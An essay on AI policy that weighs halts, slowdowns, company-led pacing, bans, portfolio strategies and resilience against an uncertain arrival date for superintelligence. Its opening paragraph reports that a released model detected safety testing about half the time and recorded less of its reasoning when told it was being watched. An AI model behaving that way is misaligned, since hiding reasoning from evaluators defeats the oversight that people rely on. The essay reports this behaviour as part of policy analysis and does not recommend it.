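Companies have a reason not to be so strict. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model even though the people running the safety tests had told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe. The testers had found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Rodriguez adds that under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

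An outside body could use a simpler trigger and order a halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, roughly how long a good researcher takes to write a paper for a leading AI conference. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is much looser. One of its two tests is whether AI has progressed five times faster than before for several months. If that means six months, AI will have made two and a half years of progress at the old rate before the test is met.

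The two-month trigger copes well with an unknown date because it depends on what AI can do. The halt comes early if AI advances quickly and never comes if progress stalls, in which case nobody gives anything up for it. But the trigger doesn't solve the problem of not knowing where the dangerous threshold is, which could be at a time horizon of two weeks or two years. METR would also need better tests, since two months of work is about 340 hours and its measurements become unreliable above 16 hours.

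The trigger is less useful than it looks because a halt takes time to set up. If setup takes *L* months and the time horizon doubles every *D* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) before the halt takes effect. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, a government that wanted to stop AI at a two-month time horizon would have to decide while the horizon was still much shorter.

| Lead time | Growth before the halt works | Time horizon when governments must decide |
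|---|---|---|
| None | None | 340 hours |
| 6 months | 3.3-fold | 104 hours |
| 1 year | 11-fold | 32 hours |
| 2 years | 116-fold | 3 hours |

A model tested in the spring of 2026 had reached at least 16 hours. At this rate the best models would have passed 32 hours by that summer, so a government with a lead time of one year would already be late. If the doubling time were seven months, that government would have until about the end of 2027. The trigger can therefore replace acting now only if governments build the off switch first.

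### Slowing down instead of stopping

The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence soon but recommends slowing AI down instead of halting it. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out Plan A, a scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look*, the project wants a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries improve AI slowly and share everything except the trained models themselves. Outside groups could then check the companies' work.

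AI would keep getting better under Plan A, so people would give up much less than under a halt. In Plan A's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year. That figure isn't reliable, but even a small fraction of that growth would be worth far more than what people could get from the models of 2026.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project prefers Plan A to a halt. He thinks any such international deal has a 35% to 40% chance of collapsing or ceasing to work properly within five years. If Plan A's slowdown failed after three years, he argues, researchers would have had better AI to study and to help them with alignment, whereas a halt that failed after three years would have given them only the extra time. At that rate of failure, a halt would have just a 5% to 8% chance of lasting thirty years, which is a serious problem for a plan that may need decades.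 He concedes that a halt is simpler at first and so harder to get wrong.

Others share the worry that the deal might fail but prefer a halt, because they would rather it failed while AI was still weak. Plan A would bring AI to the level of top human experts in about five years, and a misjudgment on the way could be fatal. It would also require regulators to keep deciding which advances are safe, whereas under a halt they would mostly have to refuse.

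Another weakness of Plan A is that computing power keeps growing during the pause. Developers pause improvements in software just before AI can rapidly improve itself, while the world goes on building hardware. If the deal then broke down, self-improvement could be perhaps ten times faster than without the plan, according to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The essay compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden structures to study the fire, though it admits that the comparison is flawed. MIRI's limits on training don't prevent the hardware buildup either if chip production continues.

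If superintelligence is twenty years away, a cap on the speed of progress may hardly affect anyone, and the main burden is the inspections. If it is two years away, Plan A is probably too slow, because in the scenario the machinery for the slowdown isn't ready until 2030. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Eight days later it published a proposal for slowing AI by reallocating computing power, which suggests it also saw the need for something quicker.

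### The companies' proposals

The AI companies and their staff want something milder, which they call "pacing". More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for groundwork that would make intervention possible later, not for intervention now. Their request is close to the first half of MIRI's plan.

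Fist and Khan support this approach in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank that generally favours faster technological progress. They want the US to take "low-regret" steps, which would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. Their readiness to prepare for a slowdown shows that MIRI's preparatory steps could appeal even to people who would never support a halt.

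Dario Amodei's plan goes further. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants outside evaluators working inside every frontier company, with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek a wider agreement. He rejects an outright halt. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from today's models.

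Pacing copes with an unknown date better than the other policies considered here, because one extra year is a large addition if superintelligence is two years away and a small loss if it is twenty years away. But its benefit depends on Amodei being right about how fast alignment research can move. If each year of research removes only one percentage point of risk, as Stephen McAleese guessed, two more years would barely matter.

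Enforcing a speed limit would also be hard. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express compares it with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, because other countries couldn't detect those from a distance. Amodei's model is the SALT agreements, which capped missiles that countries could count by satellite. Satellite images can't show how fast an AI is improving its successor, because a data centre doing this looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Inspectors could count chips and training runs, but companies might find ways to speed up within those limits.

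Amodei also wants to slow AI down while keeping chips from China and widening the American lead. The article cites a mathematical model of a two-player race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which suggests this is the wrong way to win cooperation. When the leader would pause but the follower would use the pause to catch up, the follower pauses too once it comes to see catastrophe as worse than it had thought. Cutting off its chips doesn't have the same effect. MIRI's plan depends on convincing China that superintelligence is dangerous, so this finding supports MIRI's emphasis on persuasion more than Amodei's on export controls.

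Paul Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that people should probably start slowing AI down immediately, and continue until they have the security and governance to stop it when necessary. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

This version addresses the lead-time problem. Suppose governments need two years to build the off switch. If companies work at full speed, AI must be more than two years from the dangerous threshold for governments to finish in time. If companies work at half speed for those two years, AI makes only one year's progress, so the threshold only has to be more than one year away at full speed. The slowdown delays progress by one year, whether superintelligence is two years away or twenty. MIRI should want such a slowdown too, since its halt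 would also take time to set up. The slowdown fails if companies don't actually slow down, or if they speed up again once the switch is ready but before anyone has agreed when to use it.

### Does slowing down only postpone extinction?

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, rejects all such plans. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he writes that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". He wants governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide but let other AI development continue.

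Miotti's "nothing" is too strong. A slowdown gives researchers and governments more time before superintelligence arrives, and he would have to show that they couldn't use it. But he is right that if alignment takes much longer than a fixed slowdown allows, people face nearly the same danger when the slowdown ends. A slowdown that can turn into a halt avoids this, provided governments decide in advance what conditions must be met before AI advances further.

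Miotti's ban would sacrifice less than MIRI's halt, because companies could keep improving ordinary AI. That is a great advantage if superintelligence is twenty years away. If it is only two years away, the ban has to stop the systems that come just before superintelligence, and governments would need to know which ones those are. MIRI avoids this problem by banning all large training runs. Miotti's law would need another way to identify those systems, or it would prohibit something that nobody could recognize until it existed.

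### A portfolio for an unknown date

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord considers what to do when the date is unknown. He argues that people should spread their probability over a wide range of years rather than adopt short or long timelines.

His main reason is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone confident of a narrow range has to assume that the others are wrong, though they come from many fields and often know things he or she doesn't. The experts' own forecasts are also broader than they sound. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines. In the forecast Ord cites, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gave 28% to the current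 presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later.

Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this forecast would reply that Kokotajlo had no idea when it would happen. He thinks that summarizes the forecast better than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away. This milestone is close to the point at which AI becomes dangerous, so his forecast is directly relevant to MIRI's proposal.

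He warns governments against picking whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns them against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because by then they would have time only for crude, last-minute measures. MIRI would agree with both points.

Ord then recommends a mixture of work on early and late arrival. Governments and academics should do more to prepare for an early arrival, when people will be least ready. But he suspects that specialists in AI risk may already be putting too much effort into the next few years. If AI takes until 2035, different companies may be leading, China may have a stronger chip industry, and the public may be far angrier about unemployment. Plans that depend on today's politics may be useless by then.

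Slow work can also be very valuable. Ord calculates that a book takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being too late cuts the book's expected value by only a fifth. For the same reason, he recommends founding research fields, training students and building organizations. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will remain their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

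If superintelligence is two years away, much of this slow work will be wasted, though the money and time are modest. If superintelligence is twenty years away, the work could greatly improve how well people handle it. But nothing in the portfolio stops a company from building superintelligence, and its books and research help only if someone with the power to act uses them.

Ord and MIRI are both deeply uncertain about when superintelligence will arrive, though MIRI would be surprised if it took more than twenty years and Ord gives a 10% chance that it takes more than a hundred. Their recommendations differ partly because they advise on different decisions. Ord mostly discusses how people should divide their effort, which a thousand researchers can easily do. A ban on training is much harder to divide, because if it covers only half of the frontier companies, the other half will carry on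 towards superintelligence.

Ord's forecast doesn't count against a halt. A one-in-five chance of arrival within five years comes to about 4.4% a year. Someone who expects a 90% chance of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives, and a 50% chance of a warning in time to stop it, would put the risk of waiting a year at 2%. That would justify halting now if a year's halt did as much harm as a 1% risk of catastrophe. If they instead put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the risk of waiting would be 0.2%, and they should wait. Ord supports a moratorium on superintelligence, so a halt could be part of his portfolio. It would also make the rest of the portfolio more valuable by giving slow work time to produce results.

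Ord also warns campaigners that if they encourage people to expect disaster within a few years and nothing happens, the public may stop listening, perhaps just as the danger approaches. MIRI's refusal to name a date gives it some protection from this, though Nate Soares's estimate of a better-than-even chance of extinction within a decade weakens that protection.

### Resilience instead of a halt

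Many people reject both halts and slowdowns because they don't expect superintelligence soon. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this the loudest objection to Plan A and in some ways the best. If AI is already progressing slowly, governments gain nothing by slowing it further.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most complete alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because companies, professions and laws change slowly even when technology improves quickly. They also doubt that greater intelligence automatically brings power. They think people can keep control of AI through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do without approval.

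Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient to shocks through better cybersecurity, stronger defences against pandemics and more technical expertise in government. They oppose policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands, because one failure could then affect everyone. They also think estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to guide policy, so they would reject most calculations that could justify a halt.

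Their policy is the best one if superintelligence is twenty years away or never comes, because people would keep the benefits of better AI, and stronger hospitals and power grids would be useful whatever happened. If superintelligence is two years away, better cybersecurity might still stop AI agents like those that attacked other companies in July 2026, but it would be little help against a system that could outthink the people defending the network.

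Scher and colleagues call resilience a noble aim but think it insufficient. Some weapons are much cheaper to use than to defend against, and biological weapons may be among them. Even where defenders can eventually win, attackers may get powerful AI before defenders have secured the likely targets. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence would lead to at least one catastrophic technology that is too hard to defend against. This is a good reply to someone who accepts that superintelligence could arrive soon. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that, and would say the argument assumes the kind of AI whose likelihood is in question.

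The share of Anthropic's research that AI leads has risen rapidly, which is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. It doesn't refute their forecast for the wider economy, because AI is much easier to introduce at an AI company than in a hospital or a court. But AI could reach the dangerous threshold inside a company while the rest of the economy was still learning to use the previous year's models.

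A government unsure whether to believe MIRI or Narayanan and Kapoor could still pay for stronger defences and begin counting chips. It would find it harder to satisfy both sides on models published for anyone to download. Narayanan and Kapoor value these models because they keep a few companies from controlling AI, while MIRI worries that nobody can recall them.
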